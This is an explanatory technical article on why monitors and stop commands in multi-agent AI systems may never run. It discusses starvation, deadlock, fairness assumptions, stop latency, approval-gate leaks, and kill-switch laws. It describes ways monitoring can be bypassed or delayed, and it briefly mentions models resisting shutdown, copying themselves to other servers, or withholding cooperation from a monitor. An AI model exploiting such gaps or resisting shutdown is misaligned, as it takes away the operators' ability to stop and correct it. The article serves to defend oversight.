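# Are oversight monitors and shutdown mechanisms in multi-agent AI systems guaranteed to run?

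## Background: how a monitor or a stop command can fail to run

A multi-agent AI system consists of several agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose actions and carry them out through tools such as a database, a browser or a payment service. The agents usually work at the same time and share machines, data and access to models. Operators often add a monitor, which observes the agents' actions and can raise an alarm, block an action or trigger a stop. They also add a shutdown mechanism, which halts agents on command or automatically. Like the agents, the monitor and the shutdown mechanism are processes that need processor time, locks, messages and sometimes model calls, and they can end up waiting for any of these.

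Any guarantee that a monitor or shutdown mechanism will run depends on assumptions: that the scheduler eventually gives the monitor a turn, that steps and messages take no longer than some limit, and that the stop acts at a point the agents' actions still have to pass. Engineers can design systems so that many of these assumptions hold, but in widely used software they often haven't. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examined approval gates, cancellation and timeouts in six popular open-source agent frameworks, and found none in which these controls reliably prevented further effects while a run was paused, cancelled or timed out.

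A monitor can fail because it does not get a turn to run, even if its judgments are always correct and the agents it watches obey every stop command they receive. Whether a monitor runs is therefore a separate question from whether it judges correctly or whether a model would resist being switched off.

### Three agents and a lock

Suppose an online shop uses three agents, A, B and C, to handle refunds. Each agent repeatedly asks a language model what to do with the next request, updates the orders database, and sends the money through a payment tool. A lock protects the database, so only one process at a time can read or write it. The shop's account with its model provider allows two model calls at once. The monitor takes the lock, copies the newest entries, and then asks a model whether any refund looks wrong. A human operator issues the stop command, which sets a flag in the same database.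 Each time an agent takes the lock, it first reads the flag and quits if the flag is set.

When several processes want the lock, something has to decide which goes next. The general name for it is a scheduler, whether it takes the form of an operating system, an event loop, a queue or a rate limiter. The shop's scheduler puts refunds ahead of everything else, since customers are waiting for them. The following can then happen:

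1. A holds the lock. B and the monitor are waiting for it.
2. A releases the lock. Either B or the monitor could now take it, and the scheduler picks B.
3. While B updates the database, C finishes a model call and joins the queue.
4. B releases the lock. The monitor could take it, and so could C. The scheduler picks C.
5. While C works, A and then B come back with their next requests.
6. C releases the lock and the scheduler picks A. B and the monitor are waiting.

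The system is back where it started, except that more refunds have gone out, and the same round can repeat forever. In computer science, a run is one complete possible history of a system, described as a sequence of states and steps. A step is enabled in a state if the system could take it from that state. The monitor's next step, taking the lock, becomes enabled three times in every round, and the scheduler passes it over each time. Nothing has crashed, the lock works, the agents serve customers, and a dashboard of error rates would show no problem. If the operator's stop command has the same low rank as the monitor, it waits just as long.

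A stop command can fail to run even without a lock. Van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, discuss a program with two threads and one variable, y, which starts at 1. One thread has a single instruction, which sets y to 0. The other repeatedly adds 1 to y for as long as y is above 0. The first thread is like a stop command, and the second is like an agent that checks for the command before every step and would obey it at once. The instruction to set y to 0 is enabled in every state until it runs, and the other thread holds nothing it needs. But in one possible execution, the second thread gets every turn and the instruction never runs. Ruling out that execution requires a fairness assumption about the scheduler. This gives what van Glabbeek and Höfner call a conditional guarantee, which holds as long as the real scheduler behaves as assumed.

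Lamport (2015), in *The Computer Science of Concurrency*, recalls that in the 1960s many processes shared one processor, and one could execute thousands of steps while the others did nothing. A similar problem now occurs in agent frameworks. *AgentRM* (She, 2026) reviews more than 40,000 issue reports from six frameworks. In one case from OpenClaw, background tasks filled every execution slot, or "lane", and a user's message waited for over six hours. In another, a runaway loop in one agent made so many model calls that the provider's rate limit cut off all the other agents. These are users' bug reports, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. The first case delayed an ordinary message, not a monitor, but a stop command sent as an ordinary message would have waited in the same queue. OpenClaw's documentation describes separate lanes for scheduled jobs and subagents, meant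 to keep such work from delaying replies.

### Deadlock, starvation and crash

The shop's monitor is starving, meaning it waits forever while the scheduler runs other tasks. A monitor can also fail to run because of a deadlock or a crash. All three may look the same to the operator because the monitor reports nothing in each case.

In a deadlock, processes wait for each other in a circle. Suppose a system allows two model calls at a time. A holds the database lock and needs a model call to decide what to write. B and C are each in the middle of a model call, and each needs the lock to look up an order. None of them releases what it holds, so all three stay stuck. The monitor is not part of this circle, but it also needs the lock, so it waits too. The textbook example comes from Dijkstra's *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*, in which five philosophers sit round a table with one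 fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If all five pick up the left fork at the same moment, none of them can ever eat.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models at that table. With five agents acting simultaneously and no messages between them, deadlock rates ranged from 25% of episodes for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while agents that chose at random deadlocked in 13%. These figures probably overstate how often the agents were permanently stuck, because an episode counts as a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and nobody holds two, even though an agent could still put its fork back. Episodes that run out of time also count. When the only change was a prompt telling even-numbered agents to reach right first and odd-numbered agents to reach left first, Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in none of 20 episodes.

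A system that cannot deadlock can still starve one of its processes. In Dijkstra's solution to the philosophers' problem, the table can never freeze, but two neighbours can still starve the philosopher between them by eating in such a way that one or the other always has a fork the middle one needs. Van Glabbeek (2025), in *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems with Justness*, defines the difference for processes that compete to enter a critical section, a stretch of code that only one of them may execute at a time. Deadlock freedom means that whenever a process tries to enter, some process eventually will, while starvation freedom means that the same process eventually will. The shop's lock satisfied the first definition throughout the six steps above, but that did not help the monitor.

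A crashed process takes no more steps. If the monitor itself crashes, a restart may be enough. A crash elsewhere can be worse. Dijkstra observed that a process that stops inside its critical section blocks the mechanism the others need to cooperate, and they soon halt too. If agent A dies while it holds the database lock, and nothing takes the lock away from it, a monitor that needs the lock can do nothing, even though it has not crashed. A similar failure has been reported in OpenClaw, where subagents that had finished their tasks kept their lanes for more than 11 minutes, and later requests queued until someone intervened manually.

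The right remedy depends on why the monitor isn't running. Restarting it helps if it has crashed. If it is starving, a restart only returns it to the same queue, where it can starve again. If it is stuck behind a deadlock, the deadlocked agents will still be waiting on one another after the restart.

### Blocking monitors and log-reading monitors

The shop's monitor reads a log of what the agents have done while they carry on working, so if it gets no turn, refunds continue unchecked. A blocking monitor has to approve each action before the agent can take it. Refunds therefore stop when a blocking monitor gets no turn, and customers will soon complain. But any delay in a blocking monitor also delays the work, which is why designers are tempted to use a log-reading monitor instead.

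OpenAI's software kit for building agents can check a user's input either before the agent starts or while it runs. According to *Guardrails*, a page of the kit's documentation, the check starts by default alongside the agent's model and tool calls, so the agent may already have run tools by the time the check raises an alarm. Developers can change one setting to make the agent wait for the check. OpenAI advises them to do this when starting the agent is too costly or risky, and to run the check in parallel when speed matters more.

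According to the same documentation, a check can also fail to run because of where it is attached. Input checks run only for the first agent in a workflow, and output checks only for the last. If the shop's agents passed each request from A to B to C, input and output checks attached to B would never run. Checks attached to individual tools run at every call, but only for tools that the developer has defined as functions. The kit's built-in tools for operating a shell or a computer bypass these checks.

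A check that blocks one action may still let others through. Khan found that in all five frameworks with an approval gate before execution, the gate could pause one branch of an agent's plan while a sibling branch went ahead and acted, so a human's refusal came too late. Live models driving the unmodified frameworks produced this leak in 215 of 1,200 runs. The overall figure is a poor guide to everyday rates, because the flaw stayed hidden in more natural customer-service tasks, where the models made their changes one at a time. Those tasks offer an auditor little more reassurance, since the gate's success there depends on how the model happens to order its work.

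### Safety, liveness and the word "eventually"

The requirement that a monitor "must work" mixes two kinds of property, which *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) separated because they need different methods of proof. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a refund going out before the monitor has approved it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the monitor examining every refund in the log. A liveness proof must exclude runs in which the same process gets every turn, but a safety proof may allow them because a system that does nothing violates no safety property.

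Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction between safety and liveness precise. They treat a property as a set of infinite sequences of states. If a sequence violates a safety property, some finite opening part of it has no continuation that would satisfy the property. In the refund example, that part ends when the unapproved refund goes out. For a liveness property, every finite sequence α has some infinite continuation β such that α followed by β satisfies the property.

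This is why no finite test can refute "eventually". Suppose a tester watches the shop for a week and the monitor never gets the lock. That week is α. The requirement has not yet failed, because there is a β in which the scheduler picks the monitor the next morning and keeps picking it from then on. Another week of watching would not change this. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) gives the example that one would need to see the entire infinite history to know that a variable x never equals 3. By this standard, even the six-hour wait in OpenClaw did not violate an "eventually" requirement. A finite test can refute a requirement with a time limit by showing that the limit passed before the requirement was met.

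Passing a test shows only that the monitor ran in the executions the tester happened to produce. Lamport noted in a 1977 paper that processes running at independent speeds can interleave in far too many ways to test them all.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. Both parts matter for the shop's stop command. The safety part is that once the flag is set, no agent changes another order. The liveness part is that once the operator gives the command, the flag eventually gets set. If the command starves, the flag never gets set, so nothing can violate the safety part and it still holds. A vendor could therefore prove the safety part and truthfully describe the stop as verified, even though it might never take effect.

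Proofs of this sort often use an asynchronous model, which sets no upper limit on how long a step or a message takes. Theorists like it because their results hold at any speed. Dijkstra, for example, assumed only that each process moves at some unknown speed above zero, so the correctness of his operating system did not depend on the speed of its printer, even when a faster model arrived. A proof in such a model can establish that a stop eventually takes effect, but not that it does so within five seconds.

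## State what must stop, and by when

An engineer who wants to guarantee that the shop's stop command works first has to write down what "works" means. Temporal logic, a notation for describing runs, offers a compact way to do this. It uses G for "at every moment" and F for "now or at some later moment". The requirement that a stop eventually follows every alarm is then

G(alarm → F stopped)

Like any "eventually" requirement, this formula permits any delay. A bounded response requirement adds a limit of d seconds:

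G(alarm → F≤d stopped)

With the limit, the requirement becomes a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, as long as the record of a run includes the time. Suppose d is 15 and the monitor raises an alarm at 12:00:00. If the agents have worked without a break until 12:00:16, the run has violated the requirement, whatever happens later, and a 16-second log is enough to show it. This assumes the clock keeps advancing. If the log takes its timestamps from a stalled clock, it will never show a missed deadline.

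The time limit has to be a number. A vendor who promises a stop "within a bounded time" is promising only that some limit d exists. A tester who waits an hour without seeing a stop can't refute that, because d might be two hours. Words like "promptly" have a similar problem, since a tester can't tell from the log alone whether 40 minutes was prompt.

Even with a numerical deadline, the formula has two problems. The first is that the agents satisfy it if they stop for an instant and then carry on. The engineer can fix this by replacing "stopped" with "stopped W restart", where W means that the agents stay stopped until an authorised person restarts them, or forever if nobody does. The second problem is more serious for a monitor that might starve. A monitor that never gets a turn never raises an alarm, and a run without alarms satisfies both formulas. The shop therefore also needs to require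 the monitor to check each change to the database within c seconds, for example with G(write → F≤c checked).

### Which requirements a monitor can enforce

A test reveals a missed deadline only after the fact. To enforce a requirement, a monitor must prevent violations, which is impossible for some requirements. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it if its next step would break a rule. It models them as security automata, simple machines that change state as they read the program's steps. A security automaton for the shop could have two states, open and closed. While open, it allows every write. A stop command switches it to closed, and it then terminates any agent that attempts a write.

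Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor observes only the steps taken so far, so it can reject a run only once no continuation would satisfy the requirement. If the requirement is "eventually stopped", the monitor can never reject a run, because the system could still stop later.

Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2013), distinguished events that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe. For example, a monitor may be able to block an agent's write but not the passing of time. They showed that a monitor can enforce a requirement only if no event outside its control can turn a compliant run into a violation.

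The wording of a deadline therefore affects whether a monitor can enforce it. Suppose the shop requires an operator to confirm every alarm within 15 seconds. If the operator is at lunch, the time runs out and the monitor can't prevent the violation. Suppose instead that no write may reach the database from 15 seconds after an alarm until someone restarts the agents. Only a write can violate this requirement, so a monitor that every write must pass through can enforce it by blocking them. Engineers should phrase a stop as a ban on late actions wherever they can.

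The shop's log-reading monitor can't enforce even the ban, because it reads each write only after the database has changed. It could still meet the deadline by sending the stop command early enough, but only if both the monitor and the command run in time. Schneider's automata avoid this problem because they are blocking monitors, which the program waits for at every step.

### How long a stop takes

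To choose d, the shop has to know how much damage its agents can do before a stop takes effect. Suppose it has grown to 50 agents, each writing to the orders database twice a second, for a total of 100 writes a second. The following figures are invented, but the breakdown applies to most systems in which a person decides whether to stop.

| Part of the stopping time | Seconds | Writes |
|---|---|---|
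| Detection: from the first bad write until the monitor raises an alarm | 30 | 3,000 |
| Decision: the operator judges whether the alarm is real | 60 | 6,000 |
| Delivery: the stop command reaches every agent | 5 | 500 |
| Enforcement: every agent acts on the command and quits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Actions under way: writes already sent that land later | – | up to 50 |

The four delays add up to 105 seconds, so the agents make 10,500 writes before they stop. The last row assumes that each agent has at most one write on its way to the database. The number can be far larger if the agents have queued work or handed it to others.

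Each second saved anywhere in the chain prevents 100 writes, so the engineer should look for the delay that is easiest to shorten by many seconds. Instant delivery would save only 500 writes. Checking the log twice as often might halve the detection time and save 1,500, but it would require more model calls. The decision is the delay most worth shortening. If an alarm paused the agents automatically and the operator reviewed it afterwards, the total would fall to 4,500 writes. Human decisions can also take much longer than a minute. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI's responders have to pause suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. In that time, the shop's agents would make 180,000 writes.

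Automatic pauses interrupt good work when an alarm is false. Whether they are worth it depends on how often alarms are real and how much worse a bad write is than a delayed one. Suppose all writes are bad during a real incident, and a bad write costs the shop 100 times as much as delaying a good one for the minute the operator needs. The pause is then worth it if more than about 1 alarm in 100 is real. If a bad write costs only twice as much, more than a third of the alarms have to be real.

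A middle course is to slow the agents down while the operator decides. Suppose an alarm automatically limits each agent to one write every ten seconds, and this command, like a stop, takes 15 seconds to arrive and take effect. The agents make 3,000 writes before the alarm and 1,500 before the limit takes effect. They make another 225 in the remaining 45 seconds of the decision, and 75 while the final stop goes through. The total is 4,800, only 300 more than with an automatic pause. If the alarm is false, the shop will have kept working at a twentieth of its normal speed instead of halting.

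A stopping time also means little unless the reader knows when timing began. A vendor who starts timing when the operator presses the button could truthfully advertise a 15-second stop for this shop, although only 1,500 of the 10,500 writes happen in those 15 seconds. Timing from the alarm still leaves out the time taken to detect the incident, which has no limit if the monitor misses it. Axios reports that in Anthropic's tests, half of 40 simulated attacks escaped its monitoring in all ten trials.

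Typical times for each delay aren't enough to support a guarantee. If each of the four delays stays within its limit in 99% of stops, the engineer can count on the whole stop meeting the 105 seconds in only 96%, because the overruns may happen in different stops. If one delay has no limit, neither does the total. Delivery may normally take five seconds, but it has no limit if the stop command can be left waiting indefinitely while other work goes first.

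### What current laws and bills require

Few laws address this. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys 40 instruments for governing AI, including statutes, technical standards and companies' own frameworks. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and only three, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop an AI system in operation. The others mostly allow an authority to suspend a service or restrict its use.

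Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The article sets no time limit. The provider must describe and assess its oversight measures in the system's technical documentation, and in most cases it certifies its own compliance. Perez points out that no public authority has the power to press the button. Operators whose systems break the Act's rules may have to fix, withdraw or recall them within 15 working days, but that deadline concerns the system's place on the market, not how quickly a running system must halt.

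Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the Council and the European Parliament agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Refund agents would probably not count as high-risk.

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. It has not become law and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose computing power cost more than $100 million. In the version Lieu published, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. The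 Secretary could also order a shutdown after a serious incident.

The bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident and 48 hours to contest an order, but it sets no deadline for stopping. After an order, the company would have to confirm "as soon as practicable" that it had complied, and the government would then verify this through an audit or inspection. Both would come after the emergency, and the bill does not require companies to test their ability to stop beforehand. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day. However, a technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it, and a stop command stuck in a queue behind other tasks could plausibly qualify.

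California has gone furthest towards requiring proof that shutdown mechanisms work, though so far only in proposals. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, told a state agency to recommend, by 16 November, whether the law should require a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation continually verifying that it works. The order itself places no duty on developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, was less demanding on this point. It would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", but Newsom vetoed it in 2024, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

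According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the agency's report recommends that developers of large systems show they can shut them down. State officials could also order a shutdown themselves, and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that the order would take legal effect immediately, before any court review. The order would still have to be delivered and enforced, and the accounts of the report mention no time limit for either step. The 48-hour limit that CalMatters describes is for reporting incidents.

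Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that independent bodies would regularly test the shutdown procedures to make sure that models can't resist a shutdown or copy themselves to other servers. A model could pass both checks and still keep running because the stop command never ran, so the tests would need to cover delays too. Models already running on outside servers would be hard to disable, according to the same report. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom wants lawmakers to pass the plan before he leaves office and that his administration has drafted a bill. The legislature returns on 7 December.

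Lawmakers set hard time limits in other areas. Perez cites the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request. A single limit would suit AI systems less well, because a delay that is harmless in one system may allow thousands of bad writes in another. A law could instead require each developer to state a limit for its own system and show that the system stops in time. Independent verification would push developers to state a limit, since a verifier needs a number to test against.

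### Missing stops in recorded incidents

Perez also used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, to study how often anything stops a harmful AI system in practice. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents, and Perez settled their disagreements under a fixed procedure. After Perez excluded cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained. In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was going on. Technical cutoffs inside the system stopped it in only 32 of the other 241 cases, and companies, infrastructure providers, courts and government agencies stopped it in the rest.

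In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, a means of stopping the system was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible, but Perez classified legal or institutional authority as missing in 506 cases and technology as missing in 126. But for agentic systems, which act over several steps with little supervision, the missing element was usually technology (30 of 35 cases).

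The 80% figure does not measure how often stop mechanisms fail. A catalogue of harms is unlikely to include cases where a stop prevented harm, and some of the harms it does include, such as a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016, happened too quickly for anyone to interrupt. The study also has no category for a stop that someone triggered but that never ran.

The split between legal and technical gaps is less certain still. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of incidents, and Perez reports no measure of agreement for the split itself. The split also depends heavily on counting deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, even though platforms have no reliable technical way to screen them out in advance. The reversal for agentic systems fits the concern that their stops are often technically inadequate, but it is weak evidence about groups of software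 agents like the shop's. Of the 30 agentic cases with missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents.

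## Identify what the monitor waits for and what must be assumed

A deadline for the monitor means little if the monitor's steps might never happen. To find out whether they will, the engineer lists every step the monitor and the stop command take, and what each step needs. The shop's monitor needs the database lock, a model call and processor time. The stop command needs the lock, and then each agent has to read the flag. The engineer also notes what else uses each item, because the monitor can lose its turn to those other users.

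The assumption the engineer needs depends on how the monitor shares each item. Van Glabbeek and Höfner compare about twenty assumptions, and five of them cover the shop's cases. From weakest to strongest, they are progress, justness, weak fairness, strong weak fairness and strong fairness. Each rules out some runs that the program allows. A stronger assumption rules out more runs, so it lets the engineer prove more, but the real system is less likely to satisfy it. The engineer should therefore look for the weakest assumption under which the monitor still runs.

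### Progress and justness

Progress is the assumption that a system does not halt while some step is enabled, so every run is either infinite or ends in a state with no enabled step. Without this assumption, a program that sets x to 1 and then y to 3 might execute the first instruction and never the second. Progress is an unstated assumption in most proofs, and ordinary computers almost always satisfy it.

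Progress is enough to guarantee a monitor's check only when no other step can happen instead. Suppose the shop had one agent, and a single program alternated between that agent's refunds and the monitor's checks. After each refund, the check would be the only enabled step, so the program could not continue without it. The actual shop runs several processes side by side, and progress guarantees little about any one of them. *Enabling Preserving Bisimulation Equivalence* (2021) points out that a system of independent components makes progress as long as one component does, even when the others do not.

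Van Glabbeek and Höfner illustrate this with an example. Alice and Bob, in London, have an endless series of phone calls. Cateline, in Paris, wants to eat a croissant. If an engineer models all three people as one system, a run that consists only of phone calls satisfies progress. Progress therefore does not guarantee that Cateline eats her croissant, even though nothing in London can prevent her from eating it.

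Justness closes this gap. It is the assumption that an enabled step eventually happens unless something it needs is busy with another step. The phone calls involve only Alice and Bob, so justness rules out the run in which Cateline never eats. The same reasoning applies in the shop to a monitor that has its own machine and adds up refunds from a copy of the log it already holds. The agents' steps use nothing that the addition needs, so under justness the addition eventually happens, however busy the agents are.

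To apply justness, the engineer makes two lists for each step. The necessary participants are the components without which the step cannot happen. The affected participants are the components that the step changes or occupies. A step u interferes with a step t if at least one component is both necessary for t and affected by u:

npc(t) ∩ afc(u) ≠ ∅

npc(t) is the set of necessary participants of t, and afc(u) is the set of participants that u affects. A run is *just* if, whenever a step t is enabled, t or another step that interferes with it happens later in the run.

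The components a step needs can differ from those it affects. When a driver sees a red traffic light, the step needs both the driver and the light but affects only the driver. Likewise, a monitor that reads a log without locking it needs the log but doesn't change it, so it can't hold up the agents. The agents' writes do change the log, so they may hold up the monitor. A broadcast needs only its sender, although it affects everyone who receives it. If the shop broadcasts its stop command, justness alone guarantees that the command goes out, but not that any agent obeys it.

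The same method applies to the earlier program in which one thread tries to set y to 0 while another keeps adding 1. The memory holding y is a third component, which every addition affects. If a write to y succeeds regardless of what the memory is doing, the memory is not a necessary participant, and justness guarantees that y reaches 0. Van Glabbeek and Höfner find it more plausible that a thread must get access to the memory before it can write. Every addition then interferes with the write, and justness allows a run in which y grows forever.

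Agents that only read a stop flag can cause the same trouble. Suppose the shop moves its flag from the database to a separate memory cell. *Analysing Mutual Exclusion using Process Algebra with Signals* (Dyseryn, van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2017) examines a similar case in Peterson's algorithm, a classic method for making two processes take turns. Each process announces that it wants a turn by setting a variable, which the other process reads. Justness guarantees that the announcement eventually gets through if a read cannot block a write, but not if the memory makes a writer wait for a reader to finish. The shop should therefore find out whether each read of its data store locks the flag, because if so, the agents can hold up the stop command just by checking for it.

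The write must also reach the agents. On many processors, a new value first sits in a buffer where other processors cannot see it. A proof for such a machine also needs a fairness assumption about the memory's internal steps. *Towards Proving Liveness on Weak Memory (Extended Version)* (2026) includes this assumption in its definition of a fair run. Because memory behavior matters, *Just Verification of Mutual Exclusion Algorithms* (2025) checked more than a dozen algorithms under six memory models.

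### Weak and strong fairness

A monitor that competes with the agents for a resource usually needs a fairness assumption. Fairness applies to tasks, which are sets of steps that the engineer treats as one job, such as "the monitor takes the lock". A task is enabled whenever at least one of its steps is enabled.

Weak fairness is the assumption that a task eventually happens if, from some point on, it is enabled without interruption. Strong fairness is the assumption that a task eventually happens if it is enabled again and again, even if it is disabled in between. In temporal logic, GF means "again and again", and the two assumptions are

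Weak fairness: G(G enabled → F happens)

Strong fairness: G(GF enabled → F happens)

The outer G requires the condition to hold at every moment of the run, so a monitor that keeps requesting turns keeps getting them. Every run that satisfies strong fairness also satisfies weak fairness.

In the program with the growing counter, weak fairness guarantees that y reaches 0, because the instruction that sets it to 0 is enabled in every state until it runs. This guarantee depends on what the engineer counts as a task. If "set y from 1 to 0" and "set y from 2 to 0" are separate tasks, each is enabled only until y grows again, and even strong fairness doesn't guarantee that y reaches 0. The engineer should likewise treat "check the log" as a single task, rather than making "check the log while it has 4,017 entries" a task of its own.

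A lock is harder to deal with. Van Glabbeek and Höfner analyse a semaphore, a variable y that starts at 1 and works as a lock. To take the lock, a process waits until y is above 0 and lowers it by 1 in the same step. To release the lock, it adds the 1 back. Suppose agent A and the monitor share such a lock, and A takes it every time:

| State | y | Can the monitor take the lock? |
|---|---|---|
| A and the monitor both want the lock | 1 | Yes |
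| A has taken the lock and is about to update the database | 0 | No |
| A has finished the update and is about to release the lock | 0 | No |
| A has released the lock and wants it again | 1 | Yes |

The last state is the same as the first, so A can repeat the cycle forever. Justness allows this, because A's steps occupy the lock that the monitor needs. Weak fairness also allows it, because the monitor's task never stays enabled. Strong fairness rules it out, because the task is enabled once in every cycle. The shop's agents starved the monitor in six steps that follow the same pattern. If an engineer claims to have proved that weak fairness alone guarantees this monitor will run, either the proof or the model is wrong.

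Strong fairness helps only if the lock keeps becoming free, and with AI agents it may not. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents with two-phase locking, a standard database technique in which each process keeps its locks until it finishes its whole task. On ten workloads where agents competed for the same data, they deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per trial. One reason is that agents keep their locks while a model is generating output, so a lock that an ordinary database would release in milliseconds can be held for minutes. A system can break a deadlock by aborting an agent, but it often can't undo what that agent has already done in the outside world.

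Preventing deadlock is better, and Hasan and BusiReddyGari mention a classical way to do it, which is to make every agent take shared resources in the same fixed order. In the shop, each agent would have to get a slot for its model call before taking the database lock. No agent would then hold the lock while waiting for a slot, so the deadlock described earlier could not arise.

### Requests that stay in the queue

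For some schedulers, weak fairness is too weak an assumption and strong fairness is too strong. Van Glabbeek and Höfner show this with the example of a clerk who serves three windows, one customer at a time. Windows 1 and 2 always have people waiting. Window 3 has only two customers, who may go home if the wait is long and come back later.

Weak fairness allows the clerk to serve window 1 forever, because she can't start on window 2 while she is busy, so that task is never continuously enabled. Strong fairness forbids this, but it also forbids round robin, a sensible routine in which the clerk goes from window 1 to window 2 to window 3 and skips any window where nobody is waiting. Every day, a customer might arrive at window 3 just after she starts on window 1 and leave just before she finishes at window 2. She could serve him when she finishes at window 1, but window 2 is next, so she never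 does. This violates strong fairness because she has the chance to serve him every day.

Software can behave like this customer. Suppose the shop's model provider now allows only one call at a time, and a rate limiter offers the slot to agent A, agent B and the monitor in turn. A's calls take 5 seconds and B's take 8. The monitor times out after waiting 10 seconds and retries 3 seconds later.

| Second | Event |
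|---|---|
| 0 | A's call starts |
| 1 | The monitor asks for the slot |
| 5 | A's call ends, and B's call starts because it is B's turn |
| 11 | The monitor gives up |
| 13 | B's call ends; it is the monitor's turn, but the monitor is not asking, so A's next call starts |
| 14 | The monitor asks again |

The situation at second 14 is the same as at second 1, so the monitor may never make a call. Real calls vary in length, which would usually break the pattern eventually, but round robin doesn't guarantee it.

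Van Glabbeek and Höfner propose strong weak fairness for such cases. It is the assumption that a task eventually happens if a process requests it without interruption and it is enabled again and again:

G((G requested ∧ GF enabled) → F happens)

When each instruction in the program counts as a task, this assumption lies strictly between weak and strong fairness. Round robin satisfies it as long as each customer takes a finite time to serve. The clerk then has to serve window 2, where somebody is always waiting, but does not have to serve a customer who keeps leaving. The assumption must require that the task be enabled again and again, because no scheduler can serve the monitor if one agent keeps the slot forever.

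The shop's engineer can therefore fix the monitor's problem by removing its 10-second limit, because round robin will reach the monitor if it stays in the queue. Similarly, with the semaphore, a monitor that keeps waiting for the lock needs only strong weak fairness.

A scheduler can also serve processes that are ready to run only some of the time, but it needs more memory. An algorithm by the computer scientist David Park keeps the processes in a list. It always runs the first one that is ready, then moves that process to the end. Michael Fischer and Michael Paterson proved that any strongly fair scheduler for n processes needs at least n! internal states, while a weakly fair one needs only n. For ten processes, that is 3,628,800 states instead of 10. Even so, a computer can store the order of 1,000 processes in about a kilobyte. But even Park's algorithm can't help a monitor that requests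 a slot only while the slot is busy, because the monitor's task is then never enabled.

A scheduler also has to accept a request before the request can wait in its queue. In *Modelling Mutual Exclusion in a Process Algebra with Time-outs*, van Glabbeek describes a "gatekeeper", a scheduler for two clients that grants every request it accepts. But it may never accept a given client's request, because it can always do something else first. The gatekeeper still meets all the requirements for accepting requests if they allow weak fairness as an assumption. Van Glabbeek takes this as evidence that the assumption is too strong, since few experts would call the gatekeeper an acceptable design. Similarly, a model provider that tells customers to "try again later" may promptly serve every call it accepts and still reject the monitor's call each time.

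### Steps that need an agent's cooperation

In another example from van Glabbeek and Höfner, Bob keeps phoning Alice, who can either answer or do something else, such as eat an apple. Bob's call is enabled in every state until Alice answers, so even weak fairness guarantees that he gets through. In reality, Alice may never answer. Justness doesn't guarantee that she will, because the call needs her participation and she can keep eating apples instead.

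The shop's monitor would be in Bob's position if it could examine a refund only after an agent handed over its notes. A stop command would be in the same position if it took effect only when an agent chose to read its messages. The engineer's model would show the handover as possible at every moment, so a proof from weak fairness would succeed. But weak fairness here amounts to assuming that the agent eventually cooperates, and the shop has a monitor partly because agents may not cooperate.

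To detect this problem, an auditor needs to know which components take part in each step, not just the diagram of the system's states. Until the good event happens, the growing counter, Cateline's breakfast and Bob's call all have the same diagram, a single state with one step that loops back and one that leads out. Only Cateline's step out is certain under justness, whatever the memory does. *Enabling Preserving Bisimulation Equivalence* explains that the standard ways of comparing systems count two programs with the same diagram as equivalent, even if only one of them guarantees the good event.

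A guarantee based on weak fairness can also disappear when the engineer adds detail to a model. Suppose Alice spends her time phoning other people. If each of these calls is a single step, she is free to answer Bob before and after it, so his call is enabled in every state. If the engineer then splits the step into looking up a number and dialling it, Alice can't answer between the two. Bob's call is no longer continuously enabled, so weak fairness no longer guarantees that he gets through, even though Alice's behaviour hasn't changed.

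The engineer might likewise model an agent's turn as the single step "handle a refund", and later split it into "ask the model" and "update the database". If the agent can hand over its notes only between refunds, a proof based on weak fairness holds for the first model but fails for the second. Van Glabbeek and Höfner find that only the various forms of weak fairness have this defect. An auditor given such a proof should therefore check whether it still holds when the beginning and end of every agent step are modelled separately.

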